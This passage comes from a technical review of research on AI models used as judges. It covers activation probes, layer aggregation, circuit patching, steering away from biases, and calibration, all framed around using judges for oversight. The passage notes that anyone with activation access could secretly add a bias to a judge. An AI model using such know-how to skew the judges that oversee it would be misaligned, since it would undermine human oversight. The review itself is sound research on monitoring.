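Fitting the probe to 5,000 labelled examples usually improved it further. For the Gemma models, these probes also beat fine-tuning on the same number of examples, both when it changed all the weights and when it trained only a small added set (LoRA). The fine-tuning made a single pass through the data, and Maiya and colleagues expect it to overtake the probes once labels are plentiful.

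Labels helped the probe more with text quality than with common sense. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this is because ratings of text quality are more subjective, and labels align the probe with the raters' judgments. If so, part of the gain came from information about the raters.

Using Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers fitted probes on each of the six datasets and tested each probe on the other five. Label-free probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on ROCStories and 0.77 on NEWSROOM, whichever dataset they were fitted on. Labelled probes ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 on ROCStories and from 0.63 to 0.78 on NEWSROOM. The directions of the label-free probes in the activations were also nearly the same across datasets, while those of the labelled probes had little in common. This model's activations therefore contain a signal that distinguishes the better choice across quite different tasks, and fitting a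 probe to labels makes it rely less on that signal and more on features of the particular dataset.

### Fifty judges on adversarial pairs

In most of these datasets, the better text may also be more polished. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a harder test on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better answer usually looks worse. They fitted two kinds of probe to each of 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families.

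The simpler kind, which I will call the lens probe in what follows, starts from a technique known as the logit lens.

The lens probe takes the activations at each layer and runs them through the network's final output step, skipping the later layers. This gives one early estimate of the verdict per layer, and the probe learns how much weight to give each estimate. For a judge with 40 layers, it learns only 41 numbers. The activation probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers. Both probes use readings from both answer orders, and Mukherjee and Sitaram tested them on pairs that were not used for fitting.

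The order-averaged verdicts were right on 45.6% of the adversarial pairs, the lens probe on 75.8% and the activation probe on 84.6%. The judges' median accuracy on the easy part of LLMBar was 89%, so incompetence alone does not explain their low score on the adversarial pairs. But labels were needed to read the right answer from the early estimates. Averaging those estimates over all layers, which uses no labels, gave 46.1%, hardly better than the final verdict.

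A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of these pairs, so a probe could do well by learning that rule. To test for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They used regression to remove from the probe's inputs whatever these features could predict, then refitted the probe. The activation probe still reached 68.6% accuracy, against 50.7% with shuffled labels, and the lens probe reached 61.0%, against 50.0%. The probe beat its shuffled-label version for all 50 judges.

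Removing the surface features eliminated about half of the activation probe's advantage over shuffled labels. The remaining advantage may understate how much information about quality the activations contain, because shorter answers really are better in this benchmark, and removing length also removes any information about quality that correlates with it. Another check avoids this problem by using only a subset of pairs balanced for length. On that subset, a probe was right on 68.4% of pairs and the order-averaged verdicts were right on 48.2%.

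### Where the gain appears

The activation probe was more accurate than order-averaged verdicts on seven of eight benchmarks, but the size of its advantage varied widely. Using the probe instead of the verdicts raised accuracy from 45.6% to 84.6% on adversarial LLMBar and from 68.4% to 90.7% on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. The gains were smaller on the easier RewardBench pairs (81.5% to 87.9%), MT-Bench (69.7% to 75.6%), safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF (60.8% to 64.7%) and conversations from Chatbot Arena (61.6% to 63.1%). Accuracy barely changed on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively right and wrong answers (54.5% to 54.8%), and fell on hh-rlhf, a collection of human choices about helpfulness and harm (58.2% to 55.5%).

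Mukherjee and Sitaram report a headline gain of 11.7 percentage points for the lens probe over verdicts from a single order. Order averaging, which needs no labels, accounts for 4.8 of those points, so the lens probe itself adds 6.9.

To predict where a probe would help, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier on answer lengths alone and used its accuracy as a score for each benchmark. The score was 96% for RewardBench 2, 80% for LLMBar, 77% for the easier RewardBench pairs, 62% for MT-Bench, 59% for Chatbot Arena and close to 50% for the other three. Its rank correlation with the lens probe's gain over single-order verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.21 for the judges' average accuracy. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using a probe when the length-only score is at least about 75%, and order averaging otherwise.

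The correlation is useful for deciding when to fit a probe, but it doesn't show why the probe helps. A probe should help most where length is strongly related to the labels if length misleads the judge and hides its knowledge, but also if the probe merely learns from the labels how length relates to quality.

### Creative writing and labels that disagree

*JudgeBreak* (2026) covers 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation, safety and ten languages. Probes on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B chose the better text 78.1% of the time on average, against 70.1% for the best reward model or a GPT-5.4 judge given no examples. The probes won in only 43 of the 95 settings, so a few large wins account for much of their higher average. Choosing the right layer for each setting added 8 points on average, and the best layers differed between architectures.

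The probes outperformed the reward models most on creative writing labelled by experts. On individual qualities, the probes were right 96% of the time and the reward models 11% to 15%. Accuracy so far below chance means that the reward models distinguish the texts well but score the wrong ones higher. Expert labels are enough to correct this reversal, so most of the gap could come from the probes learning what these experts like, even if the probed model distinguishes the texts no better than the reward models do.

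In this comparison, the probe also had labels that the GPT-5.4 judge lacked. Automatically optimising the judge's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks, but the judge remained sensitive to order and still did worse than the probe on the hardest creative and specialised tasks. No method did well where annotators disagreed about quality. The highest accuracy was 57% on both PRISM's cross-cultural ratings and Chatbot Arena's creativity judgments.

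### Scores for single answers

Many judges rate one answer at a time, which makes it easy to see where some of the information is lost. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges rated the same answers ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ties were also frequent. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the answer GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both answers the same rating in more than 40% of pairs.

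Girrbach and colleagues then compared three ways of getting a finer score: averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, taking the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether the answer was good, and fitting a probe to the activations at the point where the rating would appear. For the model Phi-4, the weighted average and the best probe each ranked 80% of pairs correctly over ten benchmarks, compared with 74% for written ratings out of ten. For Qwen3 14B, the weighted average reached only 64%, while the probe and the probability of "yes" both reached 78%. A differently worded question could therefore bring out information that the rating format had hidden, without any probe.

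The probes were worse at matching the size of a rating than at ranking two answers. Phi-4's probes had an average correlation of about 0.47 with reference ratings, compared with 0.59 for its weighted ratings. Girrbach and colleagues think training probably pushed the probes' scores towards the extremes.

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the layers of the network without fitting a probe to the activations. Their method, LAGER, computes early logits for each possible rating at every layer, as the logit lens does. It adds them up across layers and then takes the probability-weighted average rating:

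z(s) = w₀z₀(s) + w₁z₁(s) + … + w_L z_L(s)

score = Σ s × P(s), where P is the softmax of z

Here, s is a rating, z_l(s) is its logit at layer l, and L is the number of layers. The simplest version gives every layer equal weight, so it needs no labels. The tuned version uses a small set of human ratings to set the weights once for each model.

Llama 3.1 8B's written ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.386 with human ratings on three benchmarks, Flask, HelpSteer and BiGGen. Taking the weighted average at the last layer raised the correlation to 0.429, adding the other layers with equal weights raised it to 0.482, and tuning the weights raised it only slightly more, to 0.484. Equal weights beat the last layer's weighted average for all six models except InternLM3, where they lowered the correlation from 0.468 to 0.436 and tuning raised it to 0.501. Lai, Zheng and colleagues also tested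 a score based on the probability of the answer's text. Its average correlation with human ratings was slightly negative for five of the six models, which is further evidence that models don't judge answers just by how probable the text is.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) learns corrections from a judge's activations so that the judge's ratings match the whole spread of human ratings instead of only their average.

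### Why one study found gains and another did not

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested single-answer scoring and found no gain from probing. They used two benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, in which people had scored answers against a rubric. On Samiksha, the average correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for a probe. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the judges and −0.053 for the probe. They had predicted this, because a judge that sees one answer at a time can't favor the longer or earlier of two answers.

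They explain the disagreement with LAGER by listing differences between the studies, such as whether judges compared two answers or scored one, and whether the data was adversarial or ordinary. But those two differences apply to their main experiments, not to the one that found no gain, in which judges scored single answers on ordinary data, as in LAGER. Their more general explanation, that reading the activations should help when the error enters at the output stage, is more helpful. A poorly calibrated rating scale can cause such an error. LAGER's results fit this, since replacing the written rating with a weighted average already recovered part of the loss for Llama 3.1 8B.

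Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the level people reached with one another. Most of this gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. The researchers conclude that the judges shared a standard that people give little weight. Before any correction, the judges on these benchmarks had correlations near zero with human ratings, so it is unclear whether they had any relevant information to recover. The judges in the LAGER study clearly had some, since their average correlations started between 0.26 and 0.52.

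Mukherjee and Sitaram's sample was also small, with 80 human-scored answers per benchmark. At that size, one judge's correlation can easily be off by 0.2, while the gain from adding layers in LAGER was often about 0.05. Their result rules out a large advantage for probes on these benchmarks, but not one of the size that LAGER found.

### What the labels contribute

The main objection to all probes trained on labels is that they may learn the labellers' habits, or learn things from the labels that the model doesn't know. Suppose a judge's activations record which answer is longer but contain nothing about quality. If the judge always picks the longer answer, and the shorter one is better in 80% of pairs, the judge will be right 20% of the time. A probe fitted to the labels will learn to pick the shorter answer and be right 80% of the time. The 60-point gap would look like knowledge hidden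 in the judge, even though the probe learned from the labels that shorter answers are usually better.

The lens probe's accuracy on LLMBar could come from detecting answer length. A length-only classifier was right on 80% of the adversarial pairs, compared with 75.8% for the lens probe. On RewardBench 2, it also beat the activation probe, 96% to 90.7%. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that the length-only classifier would make a poor judge elsewhere, since it falls to 52% on JudgeBench, but the probe also falls to near chance there.

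Testing a probe on shuffled labels can't rule out that it learned only answer length. Shuffling also breaks the connection between labels and length, so the accuracy of such a probe would fall to 50% too.

The results with length-balanced pairs and with nine surface features removed are better evidence, because a probe that had learned only those features should be near chance. The actual probe was right on more than two thirds of the pairs. It could still be detecting something other than quality. In the largest adversarial group of LLMBar, the wrong answer comes from a more capable writer than the right one. A probe could learn to recognise the capable writer's style and score it lower, and balancing for length wouldn't prevent this.

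In a stronger test, Maiya and colleagues fitted probes only on the ordinary parts of LLMBar, so the probes couldn't learn the adversarial pattern from their training data, and then tested them on the adversarial parts. If the probes had learned to reward polish, they should have done at least as badly as the prompted verdicts. All methods became less accurate, but with Llama 3.1 70B the drop was clearly smaller for the probes than for prompting on all but one of the adversarial subsets. The results for four smaller models were similar.

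The label-free results are also evidence against the idea that labels supply all the knowledge. Maiya and colleagues' principal component and the equal-weight version of LAGER aren't fitted to labels, so they can't pick up the labellers' habits, yet both usually beat the judge's ordinary output. A habit the model acquired in training could also produce this result, if people share that habit. All the models in Maiya and colleagues' study had been trained on instructions or preferences, so their activations may well represent what annotators tend to approve of.

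Probes trained on labels from other sources face a similar objection. Girrbach and colleagues trained some of their probes to tell strong models' answers from weak models' answers, without using judgments of individual answers. These probes did about as well on pairs of answers as those trained on preference data (79% versus 80% for Phi-4). The strong models' answers were probably better, but they also had a recognisable style, which the probes may have learned to detect instead of quality.

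INSPECTOR, the framework in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains probes to predict a large model's scores from a small model's activations. The large model, DeepSeek-V3, scored solutions to mathematics and science problems from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logicality and fluency. The small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read the same evaluation prompts. The probes reached F1 scores of 80% to 90% when separating scores of 4 and above from lower ones, and about 50% to 60% when predicting the exact score. On most tasks, these F1 scores were more than 20 points higher than those from prompting the small models.

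Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluating takes much less capacity than generating, but their experiment shows only that small models hold enough information to predict the scores of a large judge, DeepSeek. If DeepSeek favours detailed explanations whether or not they are correct, a probe that learned the same preference would predict its scores just as well. They also trained RoBERTa, an older text model, on the same scores. It did worse than the probes, so the small models' activations must have made the scores easier to predict.

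The same comparison would help on adversarial LLMBar. A researcher could train a probe on the activations of a model too weak to judge the answers, using the same labels and removing the same surface features. If that probe also reached 68.6%, the result would be little evidence of knowledge in the judge. If it stayed near 50%, the judge's activations would have to contain something the weak model lacked, though the judge might not use that information. When Maiya and colleagues removed their probes' directions from the activations on MT-Bench, the verdicts hardly changed.

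### When the probe fails too

A wrong verdict is evidence of hidden knowledge only if some other method can recover the right answer. On JudgeBench, neither the verdicts nor the probes did much better than guessing. The simplest explanation is that most of these judges lacked the knowledge to pick the correct answer. But a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, or at a point in the text that the probe doesn't read, so its failure doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

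The results near 57% on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena's creativity judgments more likely reflect disagreement among annotators, and the same may be true of hh-rlhf. JudgeBench is more informative about the judges because its answers are objectively right or wrong.

### What an overseer would need

To fit a probe, an overseer needs access to the judge's activations, which in practice means an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation. Probing takes little compute, since a contrast pair or a pair of answer orders requires two runs of the model, the same as order averaging.

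The need for labels is the harder requirement to meet. With 256 labels on each of four benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram's lens probe was right on 68.2% of pairs on average, compared with 60.0% for order averaging and 61.7% for telling the judge to ignore length and position. The gain came almost entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. In a second comparison with the same number of labels, a probe lowered accuracy on safety comparisons from 66.7% to 59.2%. Someone with enough labels to fit a probe can also fine-tune the judge, and in this second comparison LoRA fine-tuning averaged 72.4% and the probe 63.4%. Maiya and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma. A probe is therefore not always the best use of the labels, though it leaves the judge unchanged.

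Ranking judges by their probes instead of their verdicts can also change which judge looks best. When Mukherjee and Sitaram did this for the 50 judges, a different judge came first on seven of the eight benchmarks.

Labels from one kind of task may be of little use for another. A probe fitted on LLMBar lost 29 points of accuracy when applied to RewardBench 2. Probes fitted on all but one benchmark were more accurate than the verdict on the remaining one in only one of eight cases, although a different way of pooling the data gave an average gain of 3 points. Transfer between judges worked somewhat better. Probes fitted on other judges raised a new judge's accuracy on LLMBar by 7.7 points without any labels for that judge, but lowered it by 3.1 points on RewardBench 2.

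Poor transfer matters most when people can't judge the answers themselves, because the overseer then has no labels for the difficult cases and has to fit the probe on easier ones. Maiya and colleagues' label-free probes transferred well between tasks, which is the most encouraging evidence that this could work. But people could tell which text was better in those tasks, so a probe that tracked human approval would have transferred just as well as one that tracked quality.

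## Interventions on the computation behind a verdict

A probe can find a preference that the rest of the network does not use, so researchers also edit a judge's activations while it runs and check whether the verdict changes.

### Copying, removing and adding

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a component called an MLP processes the information at each token. Both add their output to these numbers. The list for the final token determines the next word.

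In patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model judging two answers picks answer X in either order, so it outputs "A" when X comes first and "B" when X comes second. The researcher saves the final token's activations at layer 20 from the second run, then repeats the first run, replacing the activations at the same token and layer with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "B", the saved activations were enough to determine the verdict. This result doesn't show whether the model picked X because it is better or because it is longer.

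In ablation, the researcher removes something. This can mean setting a component's output to zero, or deleting one direction u (a vector of length 1) from the activations h:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Steering adds a direction instead, with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αu

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the later layers compute the log-odds of "A" as 0.5 times the first number minus 0.25 times the second. The log-odds are 0.5, so the judge picks A. Removing the direction (1, 0) changes the activations to (0, 4) and lowers the log-odds to −1.0, so the judge picks B. Adding the same direction to the original activations with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and raises the log-odds to 1.5.

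Almost any large edit to a real network will disturb its output, so researchers compare each edit with random edits of the same size.

### A shared part and separate output stages

A language model's verdicts can seem contradictory when only the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of such inconsistencies in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged grammar, logical consistency, sentence similarity, the helpfulness of chatbot responses and the positivity of reviews. They gave each judgment both as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a label such as "Yes" or "No".

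The researchers paired prompts that had the same template and length but opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For every connection between two components, they estimated how much it contributed to the difference in ratings:

contribution ≈ (change in what the sender puts out) · (sensitivity of the rating to what the receiver takes in)

Here the rating is the probability-weighted average of the five possible ratings. In one case there were about 1.46 million connections to rank. To check the ranking, they ran one prompt of each pair and gave only the top connections their values from the other prompt:

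recovery = (rating after the edit − rating before) / (other prompt's rating − rating before)

If the two prompts get ratings of 2 and 4, and the edit raises the 2 to 3.8, it recovers 90% of the difference. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, editing 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly the whole difference, while editing random connections recovered almost nothing. Five connections were enough for Gemma-3-27B's ratings of chatbot responses. This small number is less remarkable because most of the five were in late layers, where a connection may only carry a rating the model has already computed.

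Feldhus and colleagues then compared the connections behind ratings with those behind labels. They call the shared connections, which lie mostly in the middle and late layers, the Latent Evaluator. When Gemma-3-12B judged grammar, three attention heads served both formats, nine served only ratings, and five served only labels. Different tasks also shared many components.

When the researchers removed the shared connections step by step, the ratings collapsed. To test whether this also destroyed the models' knowledge, they set the shared components' output to zero and gave the models multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types. The table shows accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge.

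| Model | Components removed | Before removal | Shared part removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the shared part did no more damage than random removal, and usually much less. The two smallest models still lost about 30 points. Random removal reduced them to guessing, so it probably ruined their judging too. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the shared part is not essential to knowledge than that it is specific to judging.

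In Gemma-3-12B, removing only the three shared attention heads lowered accuracy on the clinical questions from 79% to 63% but didn't affect the model's ability to complete statements such as "The capital of X is". Picking the right option in a multiple-choice question is itself a kind of judging, so these heads may help the model judge options rather than recall facts. The shared MLPs seem to help with recall. Removing the whole shared part left accuracy on these statements 13 points below the random comparison in Gemma-3-12B and 16 points below in Gemma-3-27B.

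Such an overlap is not a flaw, since a judge needs knowledge to check facts. For this test, the researchers identified the shared part from grammar, logical consistency and sentence similarity tasks, which require little factual knowledge. Judging factual answers might depend much more on the components that store knowledge.

### Does the inconsistency arise at the output?

If the shared part carries a judgment that either output stage can use, it should be possible to move that judgment between formats. Feldhus and colleagues saved the shared part's activations while a model gave a high rating, then copied them into a prompt that asked for a label and would otherwise have produced a negative one. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. It never answered with the rating "5", so the label stage had converted the copied activations into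 a label.

The transfer usually failed in the other four models. Gemma-3-27B switched in 96.8% of the similarity cases, but in only 0.7% of the logical consistency cases and 5.3% of the helpfulness cases. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the judgment is stable and that the inconsistency arises in the output stages, some of which don't work with activations from another format. The results for Qwen2.5-7B support this well. Another possibility for the other models is that the shared part represents a judgment differently in each format.

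The steering experiments by Feldhus and colleagues give some support to both views. A direction taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94, so ratings of quite different things share a direction. A direction taken from similarity labels did not reliably raise similarity ratings. The average fell in two models, hardly changed in two and rose by 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B. Feldhus and colleagues take this as evidence for separate output stages. But they added the direction within the shared part, where strengthening a judgment that didn't depend on format should have raised the rating.

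A direction that pushes ratings towards 5 could represent quality or a general readiness to answer favourably. When the researchers translated the shared components' activations into words, the strongest included "confirm", "validate" and "perfectly", which would fit either reading.

They also used the model's own ratings, with no human labels, to find a direction in a single attention head. They compared scores along this direction with human labels for similarity, reviews and chatbot responses. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, the ordinary probability-weighted rating agreed better with the labels. So for these tasks, the output stage lost little information that a user couldn't recover from the answer probabilities.

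### Steering a judge into and out of a bias

The prompts in each of Feldhus and colleagues' pairs had to be equally long, so their method couldn't reveal whether the shared part also carries a preference for longer answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for biases directly. They had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without cues that should not affect the score. The seven types of cue were the model named as the source, length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, a claim that someone had revised the answer, and the author's social identity.

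Unfavourable cues lowered the average score of every judge, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 5.84 to 4.28 when a note said that most reviewers disliked the answer, and also fell, to 5.38, when the note said most liked it. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised the average to 6.61.

Some of these reactions might be reasonable, because a report that most reviewers disliked an answer is relevant evidence when the judge can't check the answer itself. Xu and colleagues reply that human raters found the answers equally good with and without such notes. But the raters compared both versions, so they could see that the answer itself had hardly changed, while the judge saw only one version.

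The researchers found a direction for each bias by comparing activations with and without the cue in three open-weight models, using cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points. They then steered the judge along the directions for three unfavourable cues. Adding a cue's direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered the score as the cue would have done, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to its original value. They capped the strength of the edits so that at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of answers stayed reasonably stable. Random directions of equal size had effects at least ten times smaller.

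The researchers also steered with the direction for a different bias. Its effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the matching direction's, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than a random direction's. The biases therefore share something inside the network, perhaps only a tendency to score lower. This is likely, because the score had fallen sharply in every case they used for unfavourable cues. Subtracting such a direction would raise the score of any answer, including one that deserves a low score. Applying the same correction to bad answers without a cue would test this. If their scores also rise, the correction is partly just making the scoring more lenient.

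Xu and colleagues also used the same directions to predict whether a case's score would drop by at least one point, based on how far the case's activations lay along them. On three benchmarks that they hadn't used for fitting, the predictor ranked a case with a drop above a case without one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63% for a language model that only read the text. The three benchmarks covered new subjects but used the same seven types of cue, so it is unclear whether the method would catch a bias that nobody had anticipated.

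Detecting whether an unfavourable cue was present at all was much easier, at about 97%. A probe can read the cue from the activations even in many cases where the cue doesn't change the score.

### Where 41 judges settle on an answer

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 of the 50 judges they had probed, this time with two answers in the prompt. They patched in activations from a run with the answers swapped, at each of ten depths in the network, and recorded the earliest depth at which this changed the verdict for most pairs. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network. They also recorded where the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to earlier layers, first gave the final verdict, and the median was 0.91. In a judge with 40 layers, these depths are about layers 23 and 36.

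In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch worked at an earlier layer than the lens. The middle layers evidently hold information that settles the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the output step can't yet decode. The depths are approximate because each judge was tested on only 8 to 12 pairs. The depth at which a judge's verdict settles was also nearly uncorrelated with how much a probe would improve on its verdicts (rank correlation 0.06).

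Mukherjee and Sitaram then looked for the source of position bias and length bias. Removing a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the heads aren't tied to one set of questions. For length bias, they found a direction in each judge's activations and removed it. Their measure of the bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. The judges' agreement with human labels stayed the same.

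They also tested a popular shortcut for finding the responsible components, which adds up each component's direct contribution to the output. Its ranking correlated only 0.31 with the effect of removing components, because 82% of the biased effect passed through other components first. Feldhus and colleagues used an estimate that follows indirect routes, and they confirmed its results by patching. But when they compared it on ten pairs of prompts with a method that tests connections one at a time, the two methods selected very few of the same connections. Their evidence that a small set of connections is sufficient is therefore stronger than their evidence for any particular set.

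### Why removing a habit may not help

Interventions can weaken a judge's position and length preferences without stopping it from giving verdicts, which shows that these preferences are partly separable from the rest of its computation. One would expect weakening them to improve the verdicts, because a judge whose preference for length had outweighed its information about quality should then choose correctly.

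When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the length direction, agreement with people didn't rise, so most of their judges probably don't work this way. Little information about quality may reach the verdict, so removing the habit would leave mostly noise or other habits. The edit may also have removed some information about quality, because longer answers are often more complete. Or agreement may have risen on pairs where length misleads and fallen by a similar amount on pairs where length is a useful guide. Separate results for these two kinds of pair would help tell the explanations apart.

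None of these studies has shown that a judge uses the preference that a probe can decode. Maiya and colleagues came closest to testing this. When they removed their probes' directions, the verdicts hardly changed, which suggests that the judge wasn't relying on those directions, although the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Feldhus and colleagues' direction influences ratings and correlates with human labels, but they fitted it to reproduce the judge's own ratings. It is therefore evidence about how the judge reaches its usual verdict, not about better knowledge that the verdict leaves out.

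A more direct test would train a probe for quality on pairs of answers balanced for length and style. Researchers would then shift the judge's activations along the probe's direction by about as much as good and bad answers normally differ. If the judge uses the information the probe detects, the shift should change its verdict on quality but not its preference between two equally good answers of different lengths. Removing the direction should also make the judge less accurate on pairs it previously got right.

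### Repairing a judge used for oversight

All of these interventions used open-weight models, mostly small ones by current standards. Xu and colleagues intervened on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and Sitaram left out their judges with 70 billion or more, which needed too much memory. Feldhus and colleagues found differences even between two models from the same family, Gemma-3, so an overseer would have to repeat the work for each judge. The tasks were also short, and the judges mostly answered immediately. A judge that reasons in writing can pass information through its own text, which an edit at the final token wouldn't reach.

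Some habits have simpler remedies than internal edits. Averaging over both answer orders completely cancels a constant lean towards one position, while removing attention heads cancelled about half of it. If a note about reviewers or authorship distorts the score, the overseer can delete the note. Internal edits are more promising for properties such as tone and length, which are part of the answer.

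An overseer who edits a judge should then measure its accuracy as well as its bias, using a test that includes pairs in which the longer or more polished answer is right. Otherwise, a judge that has switched from preferring long answers to preferring short ones could appear to be repaired. The overseer should also restrict access to the activations, because anyone who can subtract a bias from a judge can also add one without changing the prompt.

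## Whether the probabilities match how often the judge is right

An overseer who can't repair a judge may still be able to use it safely if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. The overseer could then accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a person. For this to work, the judge's probabilities have to reflect how often it is right.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

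A judge's confidence in a verdict is the larger of its two rescaled answer probabilities, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. To check whether a judge is calibrated, so that 80% of its verdicts at 0.8 are right, researchers usually sort the verdicts into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all verdicts in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

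The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one

A judge that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25, and lower scores are better.

Discrimination is a different property, which is how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the AUROC is 0.5.

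Suppose three judges each compare 100 pairs and get 70 right. Judge 1 gives every verdict a probability of 0.70, its overall accuracy. Judge 2 gives 0.90 to 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 0.50 to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Judge 3 reaches the same verdicts as Judge 2 but gives 0.99 instead of 0.90 and 0.80 instead of 0.50.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
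| Judge 1 (always 0.70) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Judge 2 (0.90 or 0.50) | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |
| Judge 3 (0.99 or 0.80) | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.74 |

Judge 1 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to check, because it is the same for every verdict. Judge 3 has the worst calibration error and the worst Brier score, yet its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones as well as Judge 2's does. An overseer who learned from past cases that Judge 3 is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.99, and 50% of the time when it is 0.80, could fully correct its calibration.

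The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Miscalibration accounts for 0.049 of Judge 3's score of 0.219, and the other 0.170 equals Judge 2's score. A study has to report both properties, because calibration error alone doesn't distinguish Judge 1 from Judge 2.

### Before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. When the prompt lettered the options and the model answered with a letter, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

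The lettered format matters because each option is a single token, whereas a model that writes its answer freely may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The questions also had definite answers, so a model that is well calibrated on them may not be when it judges which of two long responses is better.

Models trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated in the same study, but a simple temperature adjustment, which divides the log-odds by a constant, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. For example, dividing log-odds of 3 by 2.5 gives 1.2, which lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.77. The adjustment never changes which of two verdicts has the higher confidence, so it can correct Judge 3's general overconfidence but can't make Judge 1's confidence separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

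Bai and colleagues used a cruder correction for a model that had been through RLHF, limiting its probabilities after written reasoning to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the models they trained learned to give more extreme responses. The limit reduces overconfidence but also removes information, since 65% and 99% both become 60%. If verdicts given at 99% were right 80% of the time, 60% would also be too low.

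More recent models show the same deterioration after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. They ran the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised calibration error by 0.131. The chat template added another 0.027 to the error. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the error rose from 0.040 to 0.113 after tuning and to 0.137 with the template.

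Most judges are tuned models in a chat format, which was the worst-calibrated of the three conditions.

### Label probabilities and stated probabilities

A researcher can also ask the judge to state a probability in words or numbers, instead of reading the probabilities of "A" and "B". Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 490 pairs of answers and collected three measures of confidence: a rating from 1 to 5, the label probabilities, and the judge's stated probability that A is better than B. The table shows how often A won, according to the reference scores, in each range of the label and stated probabilities.

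| Range | Average label probability of A | A won | Average stated probability of A | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 3% | 31% | 17% | 12% |
| 20–40% | 31% | 57% | 29% | 41% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 38% | 43% | 53% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 36% | 69% | 46% |
| 80–100% | 98% | 61% | 88% | 76% |

The average error across the five ranges was 0.27 for label probabilities and 0.12 for stated probabilities. This average counts every range equally, but most label probabilities fell in the highest or lowest range, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29. The typical error of a label probability was therefore probably larger than 0.27.

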